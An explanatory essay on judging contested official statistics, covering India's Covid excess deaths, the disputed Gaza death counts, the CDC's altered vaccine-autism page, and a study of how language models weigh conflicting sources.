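Excess deaths are those above the number expected from earlier years. If a district normally has 1,000 deaths a year and has 1,300 in 2021, its excess is 300, even if doctors wrote "Covid" on only 50 of the certificates. The method needs no diagnoses, which is its great advantage in a country where most people die without a medically certified cause.

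The disadvantage of using excess deaths is that they are not the same as Covid deaths. The excess includes heart patients who died because they could not find a hospital bed, and it falls when a lockdown prevents fatal road accidents. Leffler and Konda (2022), in *The Reasons for Excess Mortality during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, accept this point but doubt that delayed treatment could explain an excess as large as India's. They estimated 199 excess deaths per 100,000 people in India up to August 2021. By then, the United States, which tested far more, had attributed 203 deaths per 100,000 to Covid.

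### The WHO's estimate and India's objections

In May 2022 the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that India had 4.74 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, almost ten times the confirmed toll. *Attributed causes of excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* gives an uncertainty range of 3.2 to 6.5 million for India. Scroll, an Indian news site, compares the WHO estimate with the later official data.

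Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, explain that the WHO had to predict total deaths wherever complete data were missing. India had not published national figures for 2021, so the WHO used death registrations from up to 17 states. It assumed that those states accounted for the same share of the country's deaths as before the pandemic. For example, if a group of states normally had half of all deaths, the WHO would double their total.

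India's government objected before and after publication. It said the WHO had taken state data from websites and news reports without verifying them, and that a method suited to a small country could not work for one with 1.3 billion people. It also criticized the WHO's general model, which used variables such as temperature and the share of Covid tests that came back positive to predict deaths in countries that lacked data on them. Indian officials saw no scientific basis for the link with temperature, and pointed out that testing had varied widely across the country.

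The complaint about temperature would have been serious if the WHO had used that model for India, but its Indian estimate relied on Indian death data. The complaint about the state data is stronger. The states whose records had reached journalists might have had unusually bad epidemics, in which case scaling up their figures would exaggerate the national total. But the government had the missing records and could have settled the question by publishing them. It released the 2020 registrations two days before the WHO's announcement and took another three years to release those for 2021, when the worst wave came.

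Several other research groups also estimated totals far above the official one. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* put India's excess death rate at 152.5 per 100,000, compared with a reported Covid death rate of 18.3. Banaji and Gupta (2022), in *Estimates of pandemic excess mortality in India based on civil registration data*, found 28% more deaths than expected between April 2020 and May 2021 in twelve states with about 60% of the population. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because both studies relied on registrations from twelve states and the WHO used the same kind of data. If those states were unrepresentative, all three estimates would be wrong in the same direction. A better test would have required data that none of the researchers had.

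### What the registrations showed in 2025

The data came on 7 May 2025, from the government itself. The Office of the Registrar General, which the home ministry oversees, published the number of deaths that India had registered in 2021:

| Year | Registered deaths | Increase over 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7.6 million | |
| 2020 | 8.1 million | 0.5 million |
| 2021 | 10.2 million | 2.6 million |

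Taking 2019 as the expected number gives an excess of 3.1 million over two years, more than six times the confirmed toll.

That calculation is crude. A defender of the official toll could fairly object that registration had been improving, so registered deaths would have risen even without a pandemic. If better registration alone had added 5% a year (a figure chosen for illustration), we would expect about 8.0 million registered deaths in 2020 and 8.4 million in 2021. The excess would then fall to 1.9 million, which is still four times the confirmed toll.

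Other problems make 3.1 million too low. Some deaths never reach the register, and the lockdown of 2020 disrupted registration. *Large and unequal life expectancy declines during the COVID-19 pandemic in India* instead used households' reports of deaths in the National Family Health Survey. Mortality in its subsample was 17.1% higher in the pandemic months of 2020 than in 2019. The subsample did not cover the whole country, but if the rest had the same increase, India had 1.19 million excess deaths in 2020 alone, more than double the rise in registrations.

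Death certificates are a narrower check, but they concern Covid itself. In 2021 doctors certified the cause of only 23% of registered deaths, according to IndiaSpend's *India’s Death Registration Improves, But Cause Of Death Records Still Elusive*. Even so, Jha reported in the *Hindustan Times* that the new documents showed 81,070 more Covid deaths than the health ministry's toll for the whole country at the time. The Covid share of certified deaths can't be applied to the other 77%, because doctors certify deaths mostly in hospitals, where Covid patients were concentrated. But it would be even less reasonable to assume that none of the uncertified deaths were from Covid.

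The registrations are therefore much stronger evidence that India's official toll was several times too low than that the true figure was 4.74 million. An AI asked how many people Covid killed in India should not give the official toll as its answer. It could say that India confirmed about 481,000 Covid deaths in 2020 and 2021, that the country's own registers suggest about 3 million excess deaths, and that the WHO estimates 4.7 million. It should add that not every excess death was from Covid, as The News Minute's *India saw over 20 lakh excess deaths in 2021* did in reporting the new figures.

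India's health ministry published a count of the deaths that states had reported to it, and the count was probably a fair record of those deaths. Treating that count as the pandemic's full death toll was a mistake, even if the ministry falsified nothing.

### How the Gaza health ministry counts

In Gaza the ministry's count starts in hospitals, where staff record each dead person's name, identity number, age and sex. The ministry then combines the hospitals' records. The identity numbers make the list unusually easy to check, because Israel controls the population register they come from and could expose a list of invented people by looking up their numbers.

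This system broke down in November 2023, when fighting shut most hospitals in northern Gaza. The ministry began to add deaths from media reports, often without names, and in early 2024 it opened an online form for families to report deaths. Khatib, McKee and Yusuf (2024), in *Counting the dead in Gaza*, note that on 10 May 2024 the ministry had not identified 30% of the 35,091 dead in its total. The ministry was separating the records it could document from those it could not, which made the data more useful, but some officials and news agencies took the unidentified deaths as a sign that the data were bad. The ministry has since replaced most of the unnamed entries with named ones.

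Anyone deciding in October 2023 whether to believe the ministry could look at its totals from earlier wars:

| War | Deaths, health ministry | Deaths, United Nations |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2009 | 1,440 | 1,385 |
| 2014 | 2,310 | 2,251 |
| 2021 | 260 | 256 |

The ministry's totals are higher than the UN's each time, but by 4% at most. The UN investigates deaths itself but also uses the ministry's lists, so its totals are not a fully independent check. Israel's count for 2014 is more independent. It was 2,125, which is 8% below the ministry's. Hamas governed Gaza in all three wars and had the same reasons to exaggerate as it does now.

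The ministry has made mistakes in this war. Within hours of the explosion at Al-Ahli hospital on 17 October 2023, it announced about 500 deaths, and later 471, while American intelligence agencies estimated 100 to 300. Officials in Gaza claimed for months that about 70% of the dead were women and children, but the named lists did not support this. Ayoub, Chemaitelly and Abu-Raddad (2024), in *Comparative analysis and evolution of civilian versus combatant mortality ratios*, had to remove duplicate identity numbers from the October 2023 list. In early 2025 the ministry deleted more than 1,800 names, nearly all of which had come from the online form, after finding that some of these people had died of natural causes and others were alive in prison.

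The deletions were a little under 4% of the total at the time. They show that the form let in errors, and that the ministry looked for them and published a corrected list. An announcement made hours after an explosion deserves much less trust than a name with an identity number, and an AI should not judge the reliability of one by the other.

Camino Gonzalez (2026) notes in *Israel broadly accepts Gaza ministry death toll* that the count also excludes the missing and those who died of war-related illnesses or accidents. Khatib and colleagues add that Airwars, which investigates individual strikes, often found identifiable victims whose names were not on the ministry's list.

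### Estimating the deaths on no list

Researchers can use the overlap between separate lists to estimate how many names are missing, which nobody can count directly. The method is called capture-recapture because biologists invented it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many fish in the next catch have marks.

Suppose a hospital list has 600 names and a list of obituaries has 500, and 300 people are on both. The hospital has recorded 300 of the 500 people in the obituaries, or 60%. If it has also recorded 60% of everyone else who died, then its 600 names are 60% of the total, and the total is 1,000:

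total deaths = (names on list A × names on list B) ÷ names on both = (600 × 500) ÷ 300 = 1,000

The two lists contain 800 different people (600 + 500 − 300), so the method implies that 200 of the dead are on neither.

The "if" in that argument is the assumption that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one makes a person neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Suppose that 1,000 people really died, and see what happens to the estimate when the assumption fails:

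| How the lists are related | Names on both | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 300 | 1,000 |
| People on one list are more likely to be on the other | 400 | 750 |
| People on one list are less likely to be on the other | 200 | 1,500 |

Well-connected families might get a relative onto every list, while a family that died together might be on none. Both make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. But families may fill in an online form mainly when the hospital has missed a death, which makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high. Spelling mistakes also raise the estimate. If the researchers miss 30 of the 300 matches, the estimate rises from 1,000 deaths to 1,111.

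Zeina Jamaluddine and colleagues at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine applied the method to Gaza in *The Lancet* in 2025. They used lists from hospitals, the ministry's online form and obituaries on social media, which together contained more than 28,000 people. With three lists, researchers can allow for dependence between any two, but they cannot rule out dependence that runs through all three. The team estimated 64,260 deaths from injuries up to 30 June 2024, with a 95% confidence interval of 55,298 to 78,525. The ministry's toll for the period was about 40% lower.

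Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) raise two doubts about this in *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*. First, the estimate depends heavily on the choice of model. Plausible models of how the lists depend on each other gave intervals that together ran from 47,457 to 88,332 deaths. Second, two of the three lists came from the ministry.

The second doubt is more awkward for anyone who suspects the ministry of inventing deaths. If the ministry added 100 fictitious names to the hospital list in the example, none would appear in the obituaries, so the overlap would stay at 300 and the estimate would rise to (700 × 500) ÷ 300, or 1,167. Padding the list would make the "true" toll look even higher and the ministry look even more cautious. Capture-recapture alone therefore cannot rule out exaggeration by the ministry, and doing so requires a count that does not use its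 lists.

### Asking households who had died

Spagat and colleagues counted deaths in Gaza by surveying households. Between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025, interviewers from the Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research visited 2,000 households at 200 sampling points. They asked one adult in each to list everyone who had lived in the household on 6 October 2023, the day before the war began, and to say what had happened to each person. Of the 9,729 people listed, 393 had died violently.

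Scaling that share up to the whole population gives about 85,000 deaths. But the sample had too many men and too many small households, so the researchers gave those groups less weight. This reduced the estimate to 75,200 violent deaths, with a 95% interval of 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry had counted 49,090 for the same period, which is 34.7% lower and below the interval. Women, children and people over 64 made up 56.2% of the violent deaths in the survey and 54.0% in the ministry's records.

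The survey also measured non-violent deaths. The researchers estimated 16,300 and subtracted the 7,716 expected in peacetime, which leaves about 8,500 excess deaths, with an interval of 4,540 to 12,500.

The interviewers could not enter northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, so they relied on people who had fled those places. If the people who stayed were more likely to die, the estimate is too low. Spagat and colleagues calculate that plausible differences in death rates between the two groups could add 7% to 27%. The survey also missed households with no survivors, because there was nobody to interview. The death toll treats an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive, although some of them must be dead.

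### The dispute over one team's interviews

In June 2026 *The Lancet Global Health*, which had published the survey, printed a letter from the demographer Sergio DellaPergola and the independent researcher Mark Zlochin. They had reanalysed the survey's public data and argued that the sample did not represent Gaza's population. Their university's summary is on AlphaGalileo under the title *Study Challenges Reliability of Widely Cited Gaza Mortality Survey*.

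The critics' best evidence against the Gaza mortality study concerns one interviewing team. Zlochin writes in The Jewish Chronicle that it did about 8% of the interviews but recorded about a quarter of the violent deaths, or nearly four times as many per household as the other teams. The households it interviewed averaged 3.7 members, compared with 5.5 in the population, and included too few children. Another team's households averaged only 2.8 members and had about double the usual mortality. *Top demographers challenge Gaza mortality study, warn of possible double counting* (Eyal, 2026) reports that GPS records show teams keeping to main roads and working outside their assigned areas.

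Spagat and colleagues had already noticed the team that recorded the most deaths, and found that it had worked in heavily attacked areas and in three shelters that gave priority to bereaved families. Without that team's data, their estimate falls to 64,100, with an interval of 54,100 to 74,100. Zlochin replies that the team also recorded more deaths than other teams in the same places. In one case, it recorded deaths in 10 of 20 households, while another team a few buildings away recorded none.

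The shelters may explain the figures even if no one invented any deaths. If so, the estimate depends heavily on how many such shelters were in the sample, and the survey is less precise than its published interval suggests. Weighting does not remove this problem, because it can correct the number of children in the sample without correcting the number of bereaved families.

Double counting is a subtler worry. When a family splits between two tents, each part may list the same dead son. The survey visited only 2,000 households, so it is unlikely to have interviewed both parts, but a family in two places is about twice as likely to be selected. If bereaved families split up more often than others, the estimate will be too high. Nobody has shown how large this effect is.

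If the GPS evidence is right, an AI should treat 75,200 as a rough estimate and give it with its interval and a mention of the dispute. But the critics have not shown that the ministry exaggerated. By Zlochin's own calculation, removing both unusual teams lowers the estimate to just under 60,000. That is still above the ministry's 49,090, though the remaining difference could be due to chance. The ministry's count would be inflated only if the survey's original estimate were more than 50% too high.

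The survey and the capture-recapture study also found that the ministry missed between a third and two-fifths of violent deaths, although their methods have different weaknesses. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation*, a review of the dispute, reports that recent studies found no evidence that the ministry systematically over-reported deaths.

### The latest count and Israel's position

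The ministry had counted 74,812 deaths by 5 December 2026, according to *Gaza death toll surges to 74,812 since onset of Israeli aggression* (2026) from WAFA, the official Palestinian news agency. The count includes 1,739 people killed since a ceasefire took effect in October 2025.

Israel dismissed the Gaza Health Ministry's figures for years, and it is unclear whether it now accepts them. On 30 January 2026, Reuters (2026) relayed Israeli media reports that senior military officials now accepted a toll of around 70,000. Arab News' *Israeli military accepts Gaza Health Ministry’s toll of conflict deaths* (2026) added that the military was still reviewing how many of the dead were civilians. The New Arab's *Israel denies accepting Gaza health ministry death toll* (2026) reported that a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, denied the same day that the army had accepted the figures.

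An AI should therefore not write that "Israel accepts the toll". It can say that unnamed officers reportedly accept it and that the army's spokesman denied it. Salo Aizenberg, a persistent critic of the ministry, also insists that Israel has confirmed nothing. But in *Everything You Need to Know About Gaza's Fatality Numbers*, Aizenberg (2026) calls a total of 70,000 "not inconsistent" with Israel's own claims and argues instead about who the dead were.

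### Figures that look comparable

The ministry's 74,812 and the survey's 75,200 are very close but do not agree, because the survey's figure stops at 5 January 2025 and the ministry's runs for another 23 months. Before comparing two death tolls, an AI has to check that they cover the same dates, places and causes of death.

The ministry keeps adding people who died earlier, as rescuers recover bodies and officials approve families' reports. In January 2026 its total was over 71,000, including about 480 deaths since the ceasefire. By December its total for the period before the ceasefire had reached about 73,000, so it had added about 2,000 earlier deaths in ten months. Today's count probably includes some of the deaths that the survey found but the ministry had missed, so it would also be wrong to assume that the ministry still misses 34.7% of deaths and correct the count to about 115,000.

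Percentages are also easy to misstate because they depend on which figure is the base. The ministry's count was 34.7% below the survey's estimate, which means the estimate was 53% above the count. An AI that turned "35% too low" into "the real toll is 35% higher" would understate the survey's estimate by about 9,000 deaths.

A much larger number, 186,000, has circulated as Gaza's death toll since July 2024. Khatib and colleagues projected it from the 37,396 deaths then reported by assuming four indirect deaths, from causes such as disease, for every direct one. The projection included deaths still to come. Spagat and colleagues found far fewer non-violent deaths than violent ones up to January 2025, although they expected the non-violent share to rise as conditions got worse.

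The same mistake is easy to make with India's figures. Maktoob Media compared the rise in registered deaths in 2021 with an official Covid toll of 533,665, which covered the whole pandemic up to May 2025. The toll for 2021 alone was 332,468, so the mismatch here made the undercount look smaller than it was.

### Civilians, fighters and the ministry's record

The ministry does not say which of the dead were fighters, and people who repeat its figures sometimes make their own assumptions. A medical journal published a correction (Mosleh, Dalal and colleagues, 2018, *Correction to*) because an article had said that more than 2,200 civilians died in the 2014 war. The article's source had given 2,200 deaths, most of them civilians.

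Hamas has a poor record of reporting how many of its fighters have died. According to Aizenberg, it first admitted to losing only 48 in the war of 2008–2009 and later gave a figure of 600 to 700, which matched Israel's estimate. Its health ministry's total death count for the same war was reliable, within 4% of the UN's, although it came from the same government with the same politics.

An AI should therefore judge a source by its record on the particular kind of figure as well as by its politics. A government's politics indicate which way it would like the number to go. Hamas had reasons to exaggerate the total and to hide its losses, but past checks support its ministry's totals and not Hamas's claims about fighters. DellaPergola had earlier argued that the ministry's data "cannot be considered credible", according to a reply by Spagat (2025). An AI that dismissed the total as exaggerated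 on such grounds would have rejected a figure that was probably too low. Trusting India's official toll because India is a democracy would also have led an AI to be wrong by millions.

Israel is a party to the war too, so its figures need the same treatment. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF killed over 400 Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad terrorists since October* reported in July 2026 that the army had killed at least about 420 fighters since the ceasefire, which would be at least half of all Gazans killed in that time. An AI can report this as Israel's claim, but it has no independent list to check the claim against.

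An AI asked how many people have died in the Gaza war could answer, "The health ministry has recorded 74,812 people killed as of 5 December 2026. Independent studies of the war's first 15 months suggest that it missed many deaths, so the true number is probably higher. The ministry doesn't separate civilians from fighters, and there is no reliable figure for either."

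## The CDC's vaccine pages: an official statement that contradicts the research

On 19 November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) wrote on its website that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based. This contradicts the scientific consensus and what the CDC had told parents for years. Researchers could test India's Covid toll and Gaza's war toll by counting deaths in another way, but the CDC's statement contains no number to test.

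### What changed, and who ordered it

On the old page, the CDC said that studies had shown "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder" and that no vaccine ingredient had been linked to autism. *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, quotes the old wording. In the new version, *Autism and Vaccines*, the agency writes that studies "have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism" and that health authorities have ignored studies supporting a link.

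Further down, the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" remains, now with an asterisk. In the original footnote, the CDC explained that it had kept the heading because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. The chair, Senator Bill Cassidy, is a doctor whose support Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, had needed to become health secretary. Kennedy had promised Cassidy that he would leave such statements on the website.

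In July 2026 the CDC replaced that footnote with one saying that scientists "have not identified the root causes of autism". Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026) reports that Cassidy took this as a sign of good faith and agreed to back Erica Schwartz, the president's nominee to run the agency. This was the second time the wording of this page about medical evidence had depended on a senator's vote. The CDC had left the rest of the page unchanged, and Cassidy still called it wrong. The Senate later confirmed Schwartz, according to Scientific American's *Trump CDC pick Erica Schwartz confirmed*.

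Political interference is usually hard to prove, but in this case Kennedy told The New York Times that he had personally directed the CDC to make the change (Swenson, 2025, *Kennedy admits that he personally ordered CDC to update website on vaccines*, Associated Press). Debra Houry, formerly the CDC's chief medical officer, told CIDRAP that the agency's scientists had no part in the change. She had resigned three months earlier, so her account is second-hand, but officials still at the agency told reporters the same thing.

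The health department defends the new wording as a "common-sense update". Its spokesman told Fierce Healthcare that studies to date "have not definitively ruled out potential associations" (*CDC updates website to say vaccines may cause autism without new evidence*). He also said that public health agencies had ignored or dismissed some research on possible biological mechanisms, according to The Washington Times (2025). Kennedy conceded that studies have found no link between autism and either the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine or the mercury-based preservative thimerosal, but said that gaps remain. So the department is claiming only that nobody has shown that vaccines don't cause autism.

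### How large an effect could the studies have missed?

A study can't show that an effect is exactly zero, only how large it could be without the researchers noticing. For MMR, that upper limit is very small.

The best single study is Danish. Anders Hviid and colleagues, writing in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2019, followed 657,461 children born in Denmark between 1999 and 2010, using national registers that record vaccinations and diagnoses. Doctors diagnosed 6,517 of the children with autism. The researchers compared how often new diagnoses occurred among children who had received MMR and children of the same age who had not:

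hazard ratio = rate of diagnosis with MMR ÷ rate of diagnosis without MMR = 0.93

The ratio is adjusted for sex, year of birth, other vaccines, autism in siblings and other risk factors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.85 to 1.02. Vaccinated children had slightly fewer diagnoses, but the difference could easily be chance. The upper end of the interval matters more here, because if MMR raised the risk of autism by much more than 2%, the study would probably have found a higher ratio. About 1% of these children had a diagnosis, so a 2% increase would mean about two extra cases per 10,000.

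If someone repeated the study with ten times as many children and found identical rates in both groups, the interval would still run from roughly 0.97 to 1.03. The CDC could still write that studies "have not ruled out" a link, as it could about anything. David Mandell, a psychiatry professor, made this point in FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*, observing that nobody has proven that driving during pregnancy doesn't cause autism.

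The interval accounts only for chance, and parents who refuse MMR may differ from parents who accept it. For example, parents with an autistic child might refuse the vaccine for their next child, who is more likely than average to be autistic. That would raise the autism rate among unvaccinated children and hide a real harm, so the researchers adjusted for autism in siblings. They also looked separately at children with an autistic sibling and found no consistent increase in risk after MMR, which partly answers the CDC's complaint that such studies overlook vulnerable subgroups.

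The CDC also objects that Danish results may not apply to American children, because the two countries vaccinate on different schedules. The difference is small for MMR. Larson (2025), a pharmacologist who sent the health department a point-by-point request for correction, notes that Danish children get the vaccine at 15 months and 4 years, and American children at 12 to 15 months and 4 to 6 years.

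### The vaccines given before the first birthday

The CDC has a better argument about the other vaccines. Most children in the Danish study had received those whether or not they had MMR, so the study provides little evidence about vaccines such as DTaP, which protects against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, called the evidence on DTaP and autism "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal link. A government review in 2021 found no new studies that would change this. FactCheck.org accepts that researchers have not tested every vaccine individually. As a claim about each vaccine, "vaccines do not cause autism" therefore goes somewhat beyond the direct evidence, and an AI should admit this if a user asks about DTaP.

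But "inadequate" here means that there were too few good studies, not that there were signs of harm. Researchers have also tested the ways these vaccines might cause autism. They studied thimerosal, which several American infant vaccines contained until about 2001. A 2013 study looked at how many proteins and sugars children received from all their vaccines in their first two years. Suspicion then moved to aluminium, which manufacturers add to DTaP and some other vaccines to strengthen the immune response.

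If aluminium caused autism, children who received more of it should have more diagnoses. Hviid and other researchers checked this in 2025 in more than 1.2 million Danish children and found no sign of harm. For each extra milligram of aluminium, the rate of neurodevelopmental disorders, a group that includes autism, was 0.93 times as high, with a confidence interval of 0.90 to 0.97. The lower rate probably reflects remaining differences between the groups, which the confidence interval doesn't account for, so it isn't good evidence that aluminium protects children.

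The CDC cites this study as a reason for concern. It picks out a supplementary result in which each extra milligram went with a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome among children born from 2007 to 2018. According to the journal's editor, the secondary analyses made more than 540 comparisons. If aluminium had no effect on anything, and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the expected number of false alarms would be:

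540 × 0.05 = 27

One alarming result among that many is no surprise, and this one rested on a small number of cases.

The rest of the CDC's evidence is even weaker. A 2014 study found that autism diagnoses and the aluminium in the vaccine schedule had risen together, but it compared national trends, not individual children. A 2010 study found about three times the risk of autism after early hepatitis B vaccination. Larson counted only 33 autistic children in it, nine of them vaccinated. The journal retracted the study in May 2026, after an independent statistician found fundamental flaws. NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism* reported in July that the CDC was still citing it. The CDC also writes that about half of surveyed parents of autistic children blame vaccines. Larson traces this figure to a survey that 77 parents answered.

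The CDC discounts the MMR studies because they are observational, meaning that researchers didn't decide who got the vaccine. A randomised trial would avoid that weakness, but doctors would have to leave children unprotected against measles to run one. The studies that the CDC cites in support of a link are also observational, and they are much smaller or cruder, so anyone applying its standard evenly would have to reject them first.

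On the other side, the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics counts more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering 5.6 million people in seven countries. Some of the studies share data, so they are not all independent, but a hidden flaw would have to recur in several countries' records to bias all of them.

Kennedy promised to find the causes of autism himself. Seitz and Armour (2026), in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes*, found that his multimillion-dollar project had passed its deadline without producing evidence against vaccines. The project is so secretive that the lack of results proves little, but it does mean that the CDC has no new finding to support its change of position.

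### What the new wording does to readers

Robert Böhm, a social psychologist at the University of Vienna, and colleagues tested both versions of the page in an experiment published in *Science* in 2026. CIDRAP's *Words matter* reports that the researchers divided 2,989 American adults into three groups. One read the old wording, another read the new, and a control group read neither. Everyone then rated statements about vaccines, science and government on a seven-point scale.

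People who read the new wording judged vaccination to be riskier and were less inclined to get recommended vaccines. They also trusted the CDC less and showed more conspiratorial thinking. The effects were similar whatever their politics. Participants answered the survey right after reading a short text, so the results don't show how many parents will skip a vaccination or how long the effects last.

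The experiment shows a problem with attributing a claim to its source, which is usually the safer choice when an official claim may be false. The second group read a statement almost identical to "According to the CDC, studies have not ruled out a link." A chatbot that gave this answer would be quoting the CDC accurately, but it would probably leave the user with the same false impression.

An AI asked whether vaccines cause autism should therefore answer directly: "No. Large studies in several countries have found no link. The CDC's website has said since November 2025 that a link hasn't been ruled out, but the health secretary ordered that wording, and it isn't based on any new evidence of a link."

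An AI can also make the opposite mistake. If it learned about vaccines before November 2025, it may write that "the CDC says there is no link". The medical claim would be right but the attribution would be out of date, and a user who checked the CDC's website might then doubt the medical claim as well.

Public trust in the CDC doesn't help an AI choose an answer. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found in January 2026 that 47% of adults had at least a fair amount of trust in the CDC for reliable information about vaccines. Those who distrust it include both people who object to its current statements about autism and people who object to its earlier ones.

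### Rival schedules and a court case

The CDC also publishes a schedule of the vaccines it recommends for children. The schedule recommended vaccinating every child against 17 diseases until January 2026, when the health department cut the number to 11. The vaccines it stopped recommending for every child included those for flu, rotavirus and hepatitis B, though it still recommended them for some children. The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own schedule, which still recommended them for all children.

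A dozen states passed laws to protect childhood vaccine recommendations from the federal cuts, according to CIDRAP. A coalition of states also sued, and Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul* reports that a federal judge in California has let the case go ahead.

The Academy and other medical groups sued separately, arguing that the department had broken the law on how federal agencies make decisions. Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026) covered their first win, in March. The judge halted the reduced schedule and blocked the people Kennedy had appointed to the CDC's vaccine advisory committee after removing all its previous members.

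President Trump responded on 10 August with an executive order that recommends fewer vaccines for most children and asks parents and doctors to space them out, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*. At the hearing of the government's appeal on 6 October, its lawyer argued that the ruling was preventing the committee from meeting at all, Raymond (2026) reported for Reuters in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*. One appeal judge could not tell what authority the block on the appointments was based on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*, so the government may still win that part of the appeal.

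When a parent asks an AI what "the official schedule" is, the AI should therefore name the source and date of any schedule it gives. It should check whether the appeals court has ruled, then say what the federal government, the Academy and the parent's state each recommend and where they differ. The case is about procedure, so the rulings don't bear on whether vaccines cause autism.

### Facts about risk and advice about policy

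Whether the hepatitis B vaccine causes autism is a factual question, but whether every newborn should get it is partly a question of values. It depends on how much protection against a rare but serious infection is worth, and how far the state should press parents who object. A country can therefore accept all the evidence that vaccines don't cause autism and still choose a shorter schedule. Danish researchers have produced some of the best of that evidence, and Denmark does not routinely vaccinate all newborns against hepatitis B.

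So an AI has no grounds for calling the January schedule false in the way that Argentina's inflation rate was. It can describe the schedule as the government's advice, explain what protection a child would lose by following it, and report that the Academy disagrees. If the user asks only what the government recommends, the government is the right source, even if its advice is bad.

An AI can treat the reasons given for advice separately from the advice itself. Trump publicly blamed vaccines for a rise in autism, though Seitz and Armour note that his order does not directly mention autism. The White House did not answer when they asked which research had informed his views. An AI can report the order neutrally and still say that the claim about autism is wrong.

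### Which CDC figures still merit deference

After the change, Sean O'Leary of the American Academy of Pediatrics told reporters that "we can no longer trust health-related information coming from our government". Houry gave a narrower warning, saying she would not trust the CDC's information on autism.

Houry's version fits the evidence better, because many of the CDC's figures come from people whom Kennedy's instruction about one web page did not affect.

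For example, the National Center for Health Statistics compiles national death figures from death certificates that the states collect. The center is part of the CDC and one of the country's thirteen statistical agencies, and the federal rules on professional independence apply to its work but not to the vaccine page. The safeguard for measles counts is that state health departments confirm the cases and many publish their own totals, so outsiders could notice if the CDC's national count fell well short of the sum. An AI should adopt both kinds of figure as its own estimates, with the usual allowance for late reports and missed cases.

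An AI can accept the CDC's count of autism while rejecting what the agency hints about its cause. The CDC estimated that about one in 31 eight-year-olds had autism in 2022, based on children's health and school records at 16 sites around the country. The figure is usable and its method is published, though the sites do not represent the whole country. On its vaccine page, the CDC uses the long rise in such figures to hint at a cause. Larson objects that doctors now screen more children and apply a broader definition of autism, so diagnoses would have increased even if the condition had not become more common.

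This approach has a weakness. Kennedy has authority over the whole CDC, and someone willing to rewrite one page may later want to change a number. *Autism scientists push back on CDC's inaccurate vaccine claims*, an article in The Transmitter, reports that some autism researchers expect more unreliable statements. An AI should keep checking the CDC's statistics. If the CDC changed the definition of a measles case without explanation, or stopped publishing a series for which the states still supply data, an AI would have a reason to stop deferring to that series, but the vaccine page alone is not a reason to do so.

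Death reports for children will soon need similar care. Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma now require death reports for infants and children to list recent vaccinations, and CIDRAP notes that observers connect these laws with a debunked claim that vaccines cause sudden infant death. American babies usually get vaccines at two, four and six months. Suppose vaccines are harmless and deaths are spread evenly over the 26 weeks after the first visit. The other two visits fall within that period, so three of the 26 weeks immediately follow a vaccination, and about one death in nine would happen within a week after a vaccine by coincidence. Even if a state counted those deaths accurately, an AI that repeated the count without this explanation would mislead people.

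## Experiments on how language models choose between conflicting sources

A chatbot that searches the web for information on vaccines and autism will find the CDC's page alongside large studies that contradict it, and it has to give one answer. Researchers have studied such conflicts mostly by showing a language model two incompatible claims and changing the source named beside one of them. If the answer changes with the source, the model has a source preference, a tendency to favour a claim because of its named source.

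When a model has nothing else to go on, it is sensible for it to prefer a statistical agency to an anonymous account. But in disputes over official figures, it also has to judge whether the agency's figures are reliable at a given time. A model should have relied on Argentina's inflation rate in 2005, stopped in 2007 and started again after the 2016 repairs, although the agency had the same name throughout.

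### Invented agencies and invented facts

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether models favour government sources. To isolate the effect of the source, they used facts that no model could have read before. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities from an existing dataset and changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or a budget, to an equally plausible value. This gave 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts.

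Each model read two tables that disagreed about one detail, then answered a question by choosing A or B. It did this once without sources and once with them. For example, table A might come from the civil registry of an invented town and table B from a social media user called @GrantedMortal7505. The measure is:

source preference = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

P(A) is the probability that the model assigns to answer A. If it is 55% without sources and 70% when A is attributed to the registry and the other answer to the user (illustrative numbers), the source names raise it by 15 percentage points. Subtracting the two removes the effect of any other reason the model has for choosing A, such as finding one birth date more typical. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders, because models often favour whichever table comes first.

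The researchers tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. All 13 favoured a claim with a named source over one marked "No source available". In the combined ranking, government agencies came first and newspapers second, with private individuals and social media users at the bottom. Eleven of the models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. The models also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

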